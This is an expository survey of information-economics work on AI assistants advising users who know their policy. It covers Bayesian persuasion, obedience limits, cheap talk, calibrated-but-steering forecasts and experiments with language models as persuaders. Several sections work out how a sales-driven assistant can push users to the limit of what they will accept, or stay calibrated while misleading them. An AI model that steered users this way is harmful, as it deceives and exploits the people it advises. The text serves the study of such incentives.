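# How users who know an AI assistant's policy respond to its advice: incentive compatibility and manipulation

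## The setting: an assistant whose policy its users know

An AI assistant's policy is the rule that determines what it tells users, given the information it has. Users differ in how much they know about this rule. A user who knows it can consider what the assistant would have said if the facts were different, instead of taking a recommendation at face value. She may then discount the advice or change what she tells the assistant next time.

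Most of the theory about users who know an assistant's policy comes from information economics, which studies communication between people who know different things and may want different things. Economists built much of it around prosecutors, lobbyists and salespeople. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) argue in *Generative AI as Economic Agents* that it also applies to AI. In their account, an AI consultant has information the user lacks, and its training makes it act as though it had preferences, which may differ from the user's. The user still makes the decision. References to an assistant's goals in this literature need mean only that it acts as though it had preferences.

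### From the world to the user's decision

The world is in some state that the user does not know. The assistant observes the state, or part of it. Its policy turns the observation into a message, sometimes with a random element, so that the same observation can produce different answers on different days. The user revises her beliefs and acts, and how well she does depends on her action and on the true state. (Some forecasts also change the event they are about, which complicates the sequence.)

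Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse*, apply this sequence to loan applicants. The applicant does not know the bank's rule for scoring her. Before training that rule, the bank commits to a policy for recommending actions, such as paying off existing debt. It then trains the rule, learns what it is and makes a recommendation. The applicant updates her beliefs about the rule, takes the action she expects to serve her best, and receives the bank's decision. Harris and colleagues assume that everyone knows the recommendation policy, because an applicant who did not know it could not work out what a recommendation implies.

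Much of what follows uses a smaller example. A product is good with probability 0.3 and bad otherwise. It costs c and is worth 2c to the user if it is good and nothing if it is bad. The assistant sees the quality and says either "buy" or "do not buy".

The user's *prior* is the probability she starts with, here 0.3. Her *posterior* is the probability she holds after hearing the assistant, and Bayes' rule connects the two. If the assistant says "buy" with probability p when the product is good and q when it is bad, then

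P(good | "buy") = 0.3p / (0.3p + 0.7q).

The product's quality appears in this formula only through p and q, which define the policy. Three simple policies show how much the result depends on them.

| Policy | Posterior after "buy" | Informed user's average gain | Naive user's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buy" only if good | 1 | 0.3c | 0.3c |
| Always "buy" | 0.3 | 0 | −0.4c |
| "Buy" only if bad | 0 | 0.3c | −0.7c |

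If the assistant always says "buy", the naive user always buys. She gains c in 30 percent of cases and loses c in the other 70 percent, for an average loss of 0.4c. The informed user learns nothing about the product from the advice, because the assistant would say "buy" whether the product was good or bad. Her posterior probability that it is good stays at 0.3, so its expected value to her is 0.6c, less than its price of c. She does not buy and so avoids the naive user's loss.

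The policy in the last row, which nobody would deploy, always gives the opposite of honest advice. An informed user does as well with it as with an honest adviser, because she buys when it says "do not buy". A naive user does worse with it than with any other policy. This case shows most clearly that the meaning of "buy" to an informed user depends on the policy that produced it.

Not buying is the informed user's *best response* to an assistant that always says "buy", meaning the action with the highest expected payoff given what she believes. The condition that following a recommendation is her best response is called *obedience*. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each party is playing a best response to the others, so no one gains by changing strategy alone. Suppose the assistant earns a commission on every sale and chooses its advice afresh each time. Honest advice and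 a trusting user are then not an equilibrium, because the assistant would earn more by recommending bad products too. An assistant that always says "buy" and a user who always ignores it are in what economists call a *babbling equilibrium*. Immorlica and colleagues give the example of a professor who always writes weak recommendation letters and an employer who ignores the letters and never hires.

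A *committed* assistant follows a policy that was fixed before it learned the facts and that it cannot change afterwards. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, the founding paper on influence under commitment, point out that the choice of policy then "establishes the meaning of messages". The user faces an ordinary decision problem and need not guess why the assistant sent a particular message. They also show that a speaker with commitment gains at least as much from communicating as under any weaker arrangement, so the committed case gives an upper bound on what an adviser can gain from a user who is fully informed about its policy.

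Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings where something outside the speaker enforces the commitment to a policy. American law requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers must register a trial before enrolling anyone if they want a major journal to consider it. A deployed AI model resembles these settings in one respect, because its developer normally finishes training it before the user asks her question and so doesn't rewrite the policy on the spot when a particular product is bad. But the developer can later retrain the model or change its instructions, and the user may never hear of it. Harris and colleagues require the user to believe that the recommendations will follow the announced policy.

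### What the user may know

In the simplest case, the user knows the policy exactly. This is the standard assumption in work on Bayesian persuasion, which Kamenica (2019) describes as using information to influence people who understand how that information came about.

A user may instead know only the assistant's goals. She then has to infer its policy from them, but the inference is circular, because what the assistant gains from a message depends on how she interprets it. Equilibrium analysis handles this by solving for the policy and the interpretation together. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a better-informed sender whose messages have no direct effect on either party's payoff and do not bind him, a setting now known as cheap talk. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains his observation. For example, an assistant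 that knows a product's score out of 100 and is biased towards selling it might convey "above 40" but not "73", because a user who knows about the bias would not believe the exact figure.

Perhaps more commonly, the user is unsure of both the policy and the goals. Dworczak and Smolin (2026) model an adviser who reports truthfully with a known probability and otherwise may send any message. They find that the decision rule that does best in the worst case is partial trust. The user accepts the adviser's reported beliefs up to a limit and treats anything more extreme as if it were at the limit.

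Finally, a naive user can err even when everything she reads is true. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, consider an algorithm that picks a few features of a case to show to a busy person, such as a hiring manager reading job applications. Write X for all the features, I for the set that the algorithm shows and σ for its policy. The informed user, whom they call sophisticated, forms the belief P(· | X_I, σ(X) = I), which accounts for both the features shown and the algorithm's choice to show them. The naive user forms P(· | X_I). She infers the missing features as though the selection carried no information about them, when the omission of an applicant's last job may be more informative than any feature shown.

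Guo and Spiess assume that the designer and the user want the same outcome, but even then informed and naive users need different policies. A policy that is best for informed users can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones, much like the inverted adviser in the product example. Finding the best policy for informed users is also computationally intractable in general, and Guo and Spiess recommend that designers optimise for naive users. They expect real people to be mixtures of the two types, which seems right. If so, results about fully informed users describe a limiting case.

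Knowing an assistant's policy helps users only to a limited extent. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it tilts its advice towards what she would like to believe. Users who expect the tilt can correct for it, but they still learn less than they would from an honest adviser, because the AI's messages are less responsive to the facts and no amount of sophistication can recover the lost information. Users who underestimate the AI's incentive to please them mistake its accommodation for information. Immorlica and colleagues reach a similar result for product advice. An assistant trained to seem helpful in the moment may stress whatever is surprising about a product, and they construct a numerical example in which a rational user gains nothing from such an assistant, even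 though it states only accurate facts.

### How users learn a policy, and how much they learn

Users can learn an assistant's policy most directly from its developer. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The Spec says OpenAI intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue, which bears directly on the product example. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Spec is "not a claim" that the models already behave this way. Training may lag behind the text or accidentally teach something contrary to it. Training also cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. The Spec describes only the model and not the whole product, which also includes features such as memory and monitoring. The Spec changes too, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest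 Model Spec* says the company will not write a blog post for every update, although anyone can look up the current version.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models raises a different difficulty, because a user could know it by heart and still be unable to say what p and q are. *Claude's new constitution* says that specific rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", but the company reserves them for a few high-stakes matters and otherwise relies on broad principles and judgment, which may well produce better advice. Anthropic also wrote the constitution for its general-access models and notes that some specialised ones do not fully fit it.

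Testing can help users judge how closely a model follows its published policy. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the company's Model Spec. GPT-4o complied on 72 percent of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 percent. OpenAI produced these figures itself, and the automated grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also scored highest. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously because they used simple scenarios without tricks and did not weight the prompts by importance or frequency. A shopper therefore cannot treat 87 percent as the probability that a particular recommendation to buy is honest.

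A user could test the assistant herself, but a random policy is hard to identify from a handful of answers. Suppose an assistant has a one-in-ten chance of recommending any bad product. It has about a 12 percent chance (0.9 to the twentieth power) of getting through twenty trials with bad products without recommending one, and the tester must already know that the products are bad. Sometimes a user can do well with much less knowledge, just by suspecting the right kind of bias. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), an experiment on sponsored recommendations in twelve language models, reports that a thirty-token request added by the user removed the effect of sponsorship on every model tested, except when the sponsored products were harmful.

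Users can also learn something about a policy from experience, though unevenly. Harris and colleagues describe earlier models in which people infer a hidden scoring rule from past cases, or from family and friends, so different social groups come to understand it differently. Small errors in that understanding can disproportionately harm the rule's performance.

Outside auditors have more resources than a single user but face some of the same problems. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations by popular chatbots, notes that repeated requests can return different products, and that earlier research found differences between answers obtained through a programming interface and those consumers see on screen. An audit that uses the programming interface may therefore describe a policy that shoppers never encounter. The commercial setting also changes. In August 2026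 OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets.

A user who knows exactly how an assistant turns evidence into recommendations may still not know what biases its advice. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a synthetic shopping assistant whose final recommender follows its evidence faithfully and has no information about sponsorship. The bias comes from the questions the assistant asks beforehand. It asks about an attribute on which the sponsored product excels, the user answers truthfully, and she never gets to mention the attribute she cares about more. The study is a stress test with simulated users and does not measure harm to real shoppers, but it shows that an assistant's "policy" has to include the questions it asks as well as the answers it gives.

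### Two questions

The first question is whether truthful reporting can be an equilibrium, meaning that an assistant and a user who each understand what the other is doing both do best by saying what they believe. The example of the commission-earning assistant shows that this is not guaranteed, and the user may also have reasons to distort what she tells the assistant.

The second question is whether truthful reporting can be an equilibrium without manipulation. The definition of manipulation is disputed, but part of the worry is influence that bypasses the reasoning described above. In *Information Design with Large Language Models*, Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) model framing, such as the wording of a slogan, as shifting a person's prior before any evidence arrives, and not necessarily in a way Bayes' rule would allow. Knowing the assistant's policy may do little to protect users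 from this kind of influence.

The other part of the worry arises even without such a lapse. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor faces a judge who believes that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, the same probability the shopper gives the favourable state. The prosecutor must report the result of his investigation honestly, but he chooses how to investigate. The judge knows that he designed the investigation to get convictions, and she updates her beliefs correctly. With the design that is best for him, she convicts 60 percent of defendants, twice as many as are guilty.

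## How an informed user interprets a recommendation and decides whether to follow it

A shopper can be in the same position as the prosecutor's judge if her assistant's developer built it to maximise sales. How much the assistant can influence her choices depends on the test she applies to each recommendation.

### The obedience condition

Let μ(ω) be the user's prior probability that the world is in state ω, and let σ(a | ω) be the probability that the assistant's policy recommends action a in that state. When she hears the recommendation a, Bayes' rule gives her posterior:

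P(ω | a) = μ(ω)σ(a | ω) / Σ_ω′ μ(ω′)σ(a | ω′).

Let u(a, ω) be her payoff from taking action a in state ω. The policy satisfies obedience if, for every action a that it sometimes recommends and every alternative b,

Σ_ω P(ω | a) [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0.

Once the user accounts for what a recommendation reveals, no other action should give her a higher expected payoff. Harris and colleagues call a policy that meets this condition Bayesian incentive compatible. The condition has to hold separately for each recommendation, including "do not buy" as well as "buy".

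An informed user who follows an obedient policy does at least as well on average as she would with no advice, because the action she would have taken without it is one of the alternatives b. For loan applicants, Harris and colleagues show that the bank's best obedient policy leaves neither the bank nor the applicant worse off in expectation. This is a weak guarantee, because a policy can meet it without helping the user at all.

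In the product example, the user's expected gain is 2c × P(good | "buy") − c if she buys and zero if she doesn't. She therefore follows a "buy" recommendation only if, given that recommendation, the product is at least 50 percent likely to be good.

### Why it is enough to study recommendations

A theory of one-word recommendations can also cover assistants that write paragraphs, compare specifications and hedge, at least for a single user. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that for any policy, however elaborate, there is one that only recommends actions, that the user always obeys, and that gives the sender the same expected payoff. They compare this result with the revelation principle, a standard theorem that lets economists study complicated mechanisms through simple ones in which people just report what they know.

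Suppose an assistant calls 10 percent of products "excellent", and 90 percent of those are good. It calls 20 percent "decent", and 70 percent of those are good. It calls the remaining 70 percent "poor", and 10 percent of those are good. The user buys when the probability that a product is good is above 0.5, so she buys after "excellent" and after "decent". If the assistant says "buy" in place of both words, her posterior after "buy" is a weighted average of 0.9 and 0.7, about 0.77, which is still above 0.5. She buys the same products as before, and everyone's payoff is unchanged.

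The argument works in general because expected payoffs are linear in probabilities. If an action is best at each of several beliefs, it is also best at any average of them, so an analyst can merge all the messages that lead to the same action.

A user who hears only the merged message "buy" cannot tell an excellent product from a decent one, which would matter if she could afford only one. The argument also holds only if the assistant knows her threshold for buying. If some users buy at 50 percent and others demand 80, a single "buy" will not serve them all.

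### How far an assistant can push an informed user

Suppose the assistant recommends every good product and a share q of the bad ones. Write μ for the prior probability that a product is good, v for what a good product is worth and c for its price. The user gains v − c on each good product she buys and loses c on each bad one, so she obeys "buy" as long as μ(v − c) ≥ (1 − μ)qc, or

q ≤ μ/(1 − μ) × (v/c − 1).

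With μ = 0.3 and v = 2c, the limit is 3/7, or about 0.43.

| Share q of bad products recommended | Posterior after "buy" | Products the informed user buys | Informed user's average gain | Naive user's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 0.3c | 0.3c |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 44% | 0.16c | 0.16c |
| 3/7 | 0.5 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0% | 0 | −0.05c |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0% | 0 | −0.4c |

At the limit, the assistant sells twice as much as an honest one would, and the user's gain falls from 0.3c to zero. She knows all of this, including that a product the assistant tells her to buy is as likely to be bad as good. On average, she does equally well whether she buys it or not.

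Up to the limit of 3/7, the informed user behaves exactly like the naive one. Her knowledge protects her only by keeping the assistant from going past that limit. If she were naive, the assistant would recommend everything and leave her 0.4c worse off on average. Knowing the policy is therefore worth 0.4c to her, but she ends up only as well off as she would be with no assistant.

No policy can get her to buy more than 60 percent of the products. Her posteriors must average out to her prior of 0.3, because she cannot expect advice to move her beliefs in a particular direction. She buys only when her posterior is at least 0.5, so if she bought more than 60 percent of the products, those purchases alone would push the average above 0.3.

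This has the same structure as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor problem, with a guilty defendant in place of a good product and a conviction in place of a sale. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. The judge, who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, is then right 70 percent of the time. She would be right just as often if she acquitted everyone without hearing from the prosecutor.

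They show that two features of this solution hold much more widely. When the user takes the action the sender likes least, she is certain that it is right, because the sender gains nothing by withholding a recommendation for a good product. When she does what the sender wants, she is indifferent between that and another action, because if she were more confident than she needed to be, the sender could recommend bad products more often. The solution assumes that she buys when indifferent, but this assumption matters little. With q at 0.42 instead of 3/7, she strictly prefers to buy, and sales are still above 59 percent.

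Steering increases sales because the user either buys or doesn't. If she bought an amount proportional to her posterior, total sales would be the same under every policy, because her average posterior is fixed. The assistant also wouldn't need to steer a user with a prior of 0.6, who buys anyway.

The assistant takes the whole benefit partly because it commits first. Suppose the user could bind herself in advance to ignore any "buy" that left less than a 90 percent chance that the product was good. The assistant would then do best by setting q to about 0.05 and selling 33 percent of products, and the user would keep a gain of about 0.27c. *Information Bargaining* (2025) argues that the sender's advantage (here, the assistant's) comes from proposing first as well as from its private information. Its experiments used language models as players and kept only the two of five (OpenAI's o3 and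 DeepSeek-R1) whose play matched established theory. The results resembled those of bargaining games, but that is weak evidence about people. A single shopper would find it hard to keep her threat to ignore weaker recommendations, because once the assistant's policy is in place, she loses by refusing a product that is 70 percent likely to be good.

### Calibrated forecasts can also steer

An assistant could give the probability that a product is good instead of a recommendation. Suppose the sales-maximising assistant says "50 percent" wherever it would have said "buy", and "0 percent" otherwise. Half of the products it puts at 50 percent are good, and none of those it puts at 0 percent are. Its forecasts are *calibrated*, meaning that events given a certain probability occur with that frequency, so a user who audits its record will find nothing wrong. Yet the assistant knew whether each product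 was good, and it sells twice as much this way as it would by telling the user.

Calibrated forecasts can therefore differ greatly in how much information they provide. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) gives the extreme case of a forecaster that is calibrated but useless because it ignores its observations and always announces the base rate, which would be 30 percent for every product here.

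Calibration guarantees that the user can take the forecasts at face value. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that, if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, acting as though each forecast were correct is the best way to use it in any decision, and that only calibrated forecasters have this property. The theorem concerns the best use of the forecast alone, and does not compare the user's results with what she could have achieved if the assistant had told her everything it knew.

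Even that guarantee is limited, because a user may use a forecast to draw conclusions about more than the event it predicts. *2-Step Agent* (2026) constructs a perfectly calibrated predictor of outcomes whose forecasts could arise whether the treatment helps or harms, depending on how much treatment people received in the past. A user who is mistaken about past treatment applies Bayes' rule, infers the wrong effect, and makes a worse decision than she would have without the prediction.

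The product example assumes that the user knows the policy. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) drops that assumption. Its decision-maker knows neither the forecaster's strategy nor the process that generates events, and only keeps a record of past forecasts and outcomes. He believes each forecast as long as the record looks calibrated. When it does not, the forecaster incurs a penalty.

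They illustrate the test with weather that has a 0.8 probability of staying the same the next day. A truthful forecaster announces an 80 percent chance of rain after a wet day and 20 percent after a dry one. Over ten days, a vaguer forecaster who announces only 60 and 40 percent also passes, because it rains on three of the five days given 60 percent and two of the five given 40. A forecaster who exaggerates to 100 and 0 percent fails. The test therefore rules out exaggerated forecasts but allows forecasts that are less informative than the forecaster could give.

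Jain and Perchet prove that, in the long run, any calibrated pattern of forecasts can be obtained by pooling truthful forecasts in this way, with weights that keep the averages right. A well-informed forecaster can therefore do exactly as well without a commitment as it would by committing to the best Bayesian persuasion policy. The proof requires a stable random process and a penalty high enough that the forecaster never benefits from failing the test.

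Their application is a financial platform that knows each day whether the chance of a rising market is 5 or 95 percent. The platform profits from both a reputation for precision and the time users spend on it, and users stay longer when forecasts are vague. For some weights on these two goals, its best policy is to announce only 15 and 85 percent. To stay calibrated, it has to say "85 percent" on one in nine of the days when it knows the true chance is 5 percent. On those days, an investor who trusts the platform acts on a forecast the platform knows is badly wrong, even though its forecasts are calibrated overall.

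Checking calibration is still better than some alternatives. Jain and Perchet show that a decision-maker who follows calibrated forecasts does at least as well in the long run as by always taking any one action. If the decision-maker instead uses a common type of learning rule that favours the actions that have worked best so far, the forecaster can guarantee itself at least as good a result as it could against someone who checks calibration, and sometimes a better one.

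Other researchers study the problem from the designer's side. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) looks for the predictor that best serves its designer's goals within a fixed limit on calibration error. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm for learning the predictor that is best for the designer, among those calibrated with respect to the decisions users face. A developer could therefore compute how to steer users while staying within the limits of calibration.

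### When the assistant advises on several things at once

An informed user gains nothing from a sales-maximising assistant when she is considering a single product, but she can do better when she faces several related decisions. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a user who guesses n unknown bits, each 0 or 1, and earns a point for each correct guess. The assistant sees all the bits, commits to a policy and is built to make her guess 1 as often as possible. If a 1 stands for a good product and guessing 1 stands for buying it, this is the product example with n products and the same 50 percent threshold. The bits may be correlated, as the quality of products from one factory would be.

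Let R₀ be the score she expects if she guesses from the prior alone. Let R_max be the highest score she can get under any policy that is optimal for the assistant. Yachbes and Tardos prove that

R_max ≤ (n + R₀)/2.

The assistant's advice thus closes at most half of the gap between her unaided score and a perfect one. Since she can always get at least half the bits right on average by guessing from the prior, R_max is at most 3/2 of R₀. This is an upper bound on how much the advice helps her, despite the word "guarantees" in the title. Obedience ensures that she scores at least R₀.

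The proof starts from a trade-off between the user's score and the assistant's. For each bit, the user gets a point if her guess is correct, and the assistant gets a point if her guess is 1. Their combined score for a bit is at most 1 plus its true value. If R and S are the expected total scores of the user and the assistant, and P is the expected number of 1s in the true string, then summing over all n bits gives R + S ≤ n + P. A higher expected score for the assistant therefore lowers the maximum the user can expect.

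The last step is to show that an optimal assistant scores highly, and Yachbes and Tardos do this by describing a policy the assistant can always use. The assistant takes the true string of bits, draws a second string at random from the prior, and shows the user both without revealing which is real. Each is equally likely to be the true one. Wherever at least one of them has a 1, the chance that the true bit is 1 is at least half, so the user is willing to guess 1. If bit i is 1 with probability p_i, the assistant scores on it with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)², because it misses only when both strings have a 0. Its optimal policy must do at least this well overall, and substituting that score into the trade-off gives the bound after some algebra.

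If the bits are independent, the user gains nothing, because the assistant can apply the policy from the product example to each bit separately, which keeps her score at R₀. If the correlation is weak, in the sense that every string has at least 1 − η times the probability it would have under independence, she gains at most ηn points.

Correlation between the bits helps the user because the assistant cannot keep her unsure about one bit without revealing something about the others. Yachbes and Tardos construct a case with six bits and only six possible strings, in which she expects 3.1 points alone and 3.9 under the assistant's best policy, a ratio of 39/31 or about 1.26. One recommendation in that policy pools the strings 100101 and 100110, which leaves her unsure about the last two bits but certain of the first four. If the bits were independent with the same individual probabilities, the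 assistant could get her to guess 1 for an average of 5.8 bits. The correlation limits it to 5, and the user gains the difference of 0.8 points.

The largest possible ratio lies somewhere between 39/31 and 3/2, and nobody has yet determined it. The model also assumes an assistant that sees everything and a user whose points simply add up. (Many users who each decide about one thing raise further problems, because each one's best action may depend on what the others do.)

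### An experiment with repeated recommendations

Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, tested the obedience limit in GLEE, a competition in which software agents bargain, negotiate and sell to one another and to people. In each of the selling game's 20 rounds, the seller has a product of high or low quality and chooses whether to recommend it, and the buyer decides whether to buy. Galat and Rizoiu's agents always recommended high-quality products and recommended low-quality ones with probability q, which the researchers randomly set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 for each game. The researchers fixed their hypotheses, tests and stopping time before looking at any sellers' results. They assigned 7,391 games and ran the main tests on the 6,425 that used plain standard wording or simple yes-or-no messages.

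In some games, the formula above gave a limit on q of 1 or more, so an informed buyer would obey even a seller who recommended everything. In these games, switching from honest recommendations to recommending everything raised the share of products sold from 0.613 to 0.807, an increase of 0.194 (95 percent confidence interval 0.147 to 0.241). In games where the limit was below 1, the same switch lowered the share sold by 0.067.

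Both effects have the sign that the obedience condition implies, but they are far from the predicted sizes. In the favourable games, buyers were more suspicious than the theory implies. Fully informed buyers would have bought everything, but the observed increase was only 52 percent of the increase this would have produced. The benchmark implies that about 63 percent of products in these games were good, so buyers seem to have almost always followed honest sellers and resisted sellers who recommended everything. In the unfavourable games, buyers were much too trusting. Informed buyers should stop buying altogether from a seller who recommends everything, but the observed drop was only 0.067.

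Buyers also changed their behaviour during a game. With sellers who recommended everything, the purchase rate fell from 0.78 in the first round to 0.46 in the sixth, the same as for honest sellers. These rates appear to pool both kinds of game, since average sales in the favourable ones stayed much higher. The decline between early and late rounds was 0.123 larger than with honest sellers. An informed user would know q from the start, so her response would not change in this way.

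The experiment's main limit as a test of the theory is that nobody announced the sellers' policy to the buyers, who had to infer it from what they bought. The sellers also hadn't committed to a policy, so the early rounds resemble cheap talk more than Bayesian persuasion. The buyers were a mixed pool of agents and humans that changed from hour to hour, and the analysis does not account for repeated encounters with the same opponent. The study appeared in the competition track of a workshop. When Galat and Rizoiu compared a selling rule based on their findings with their existing one, they measured an improvement of 0.038, with a confidence interval that included zero.

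One of their later observations is relevant to the prediction that a steered user gains almost nothing by following the advice. When the limit was between 1 and 2, obeying a seller who recommended everything was rational but only modestly profitable, and recommending everything did worse in all three comparisons. Sales improved where the limit was above 2. The comparisons were made after the fact and were not randomised, but they suggest that an assistant would have to leave real users a clear gain from following its advice.

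### Language models as persuaders and receivers

Language models can play both parts in these games. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) uses them to search for good policies when the messages are ordinary text, such as recommendation letters, rather than signals from a short list.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had models argue for claims from online debates and measured how far a second model, the receiver (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), moved towards the claim. Stronger models of the time, such as DeepSeek-R1, achieved larger shifts and varied more in what they disclosed and when. After reinforcement learning, a three-billion-parameter Llama model performed comparably to much larger ones, and its gains carried over to receivers it had not trained against. Forty-five people reviewed 149 transcripts and on the whole found the receiver's changes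 of mind reasonable in direction and size, but they were not themselves the targets of the persuasion. In the training set-up, the receiver saw the message, the prior and its own payoffs but not the persuader's policy, so it was not an informed user.

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models update their beliefs as receivers in a persuasion game. They took trials from the 1674–1913 records of the Old Bailey, a London criminal court, and revealed the evidence in stages to a model playing the court. Without special instructions, the large models approximated Bayesian updating. Stronger evidence moved them further, and the order of the evidence mattered only somewhat. Their stated beliefs correlated moderately with the Bayesian posteriors that the researchers could calculate.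 Small models were noisier.

Cheng and colleagues also instructed models to follow several formulas that psychologists and economists use to describe people who depart from Bayes' rule. Two of them change the outcome of the product example. In one, a conservative user moves only part of the way from her prior to the correct posterior. If she moves 80 percent of the way and q is 3/7, a "buy" recommendation raises her belief only to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46, and she declines. The assistant has to cut q to about 0.35 before she will buy, so she benefits from her conservatism, with an average gain of about 0.05c.

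By contrast, a user who gives too little weight to the base rate can do worse than with no assistant, even if she knows the policy exactly. Suppose she applies Bayes' rule with the square root of the prior odds instead of the odds themselves. The assistant can then raise q to 0.65 and sell 76 percent of products, and she loses about 0.16c on average. The guarantee that advice cannot hurt an informed user therefore requires that she also reason correctly.

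Developers could train persuaders to handle such differences. Cheng and colleagues found that small models trained against varied simulated decision-makers shifted beliefs by 2.5 to 12 percent more than models trained only against Bayesian ones, even when the target was GPT-5-mini.

### When users do not always follow advice

The obedience condition assumes that a user follows advice whenever it is in her interest. But people also deviate from advice because they misunderstand it, distrust it or cannot carry it out. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows that when users deviate for such reasons, an assistant with no goals of its own can do harm by recommending the best course of action.

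In their example, a user chooses left or right. Left ends the task with a payoff of 0.5. Right leads to another choice, in which right pays 1 and left costs 1. The best plan is to go right twice. An inexperienced user left to herself goes left at once and earns 0.5, and if she ever reached the second choice she would pick at random. An assistant suggests "right" both times, and she accepts each suggestion with probability α. Her expected payoff is

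(1 − α)/2 + α².

This is below 0.5 whenever α is between 0 and 1/2, and about 0.44 at α = 0.25. The first suggestion puts her in a position where she needs the second, which she will probably ignore. A user who understood this about herself would be right to reject the first suggestion, so whether she follows advice at one step depends on what she expects to do later.

Dieckow and Murena's remedy is for the assistant to plan around the user's behaviour, estimating from her choices how often she accepts suggestions and what she does otherwise. In simulated navigation tasks where users accepted 30 percent of suggestions or fewer, this clearly outperformed suggesting the task's best actions. Performance suffered most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept. They tested the method only on simulated users in a toy environment.

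## When honest advice is an equilibrium

Without commitment, the sales-maximising assistant in the product example babbles, which leaves both it and the user worse off than honest advice would. Many conflicts of interest are milder, and a mild conflict allows some honest communication.

### Why full honesty unravels

Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk expresses the size of the conflict as a number. Suppose a user asks what share of her savings to put into a fund. The right share, ω, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the assistant observes it. If she invests a share a, her loss is (a − ω)². The assistant earns a fee on what she invests, so its loss is (a − ω − b)², where b is its bias. If b = 0.1, the assistant does best when she invests 0.1 more than she should.

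If the user takes the assistant's number at face value, the assistant reports 0.6 when the right share is 0.5. If she knows about the bias and subtracts 0.1, the assistant gains by reporting 0.7 instead. No correction rule removes this incentive. As long as she can work out the exact share from the message, an assistant that sees 0.5 can send whatever message she would interpret as 0.6, so full honesty is not an equilibrium.

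She can still believe the assistant about ranges. In the most informative equilibrium, it uses two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and she invests the average share for the range it reports, either 0.15 or 0.65. When the right share is exactly 0.3, the assistant would like her to invest 0.4. Both 0.15 and 0.65 are 0.25 away from that, so it is indifferent between the two messages. If the right share is lower, it prefers to say "below 0.3", and if it is higher, it prefers to say "above 0.3", so it never gains by lying.

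The upper range is longer because a high message has to be vague enough that the assistant is not tempted to send it when the share is low. In general, each range in this model is 4b longer than the one below it, and N ranges fit only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1 (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026, *Truthful AI Advisors*). For b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 with two ranges and 1.2 with three, so two is the maximum. Once b reaches 0.25, two ranges no longer fit and babbling is the only equilibrium.

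| With b = 0.1 | User's average loss | Assistant's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full honesty (not an equilibrium) | 0 | 0.010 |
| "Below 0.3" or "above 0.3" | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Babbling | 0.083 | 0.093 |

Both messages in the equilibrium are true, but the reporting is not fully truthful because the assistant knows the exact share and withholds it. The assistant's bias also leaves it worse off on average than if it could commit to giving the exact share.

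### Language models in the cheap-talk game

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had language models play the assistant in this game. Each model received the state, its bias and the payoff rule, then wrote a short message. The researchers preregistered a design with four models and 12,000 calls, then extended it to eight models and 39,569 calls. They left one model, Llama-3.3-70B, out of the pooled results because it broke the required format too often.

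They measured how much of the information about the state each message carried, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it).

| Bias b | Ranges in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

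The models revealed nearly everything, typically by stating the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of messages, counting those written under a prompt that stressed honesty, were within 0.002 of that sum. An informed user subtracts the bias and loses almost nothing. A naive user acts on the inflated number, which is the outcome the assistant's bias favors. Even so, a naive user can lose less from a small, steady exaggeration than an informed user loses from vague messages. At a bias of 0.12, the naive user's average loss would be about 0.014, while an informed user in the two-range equilibrium would lose about 0.035.

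Lack of ability does not fully explain the models' failure to play the equilibrium. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many ranges the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) stated a correct range in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. The formula is standard, so the reasoning models may have remembered it instead of deriving it.

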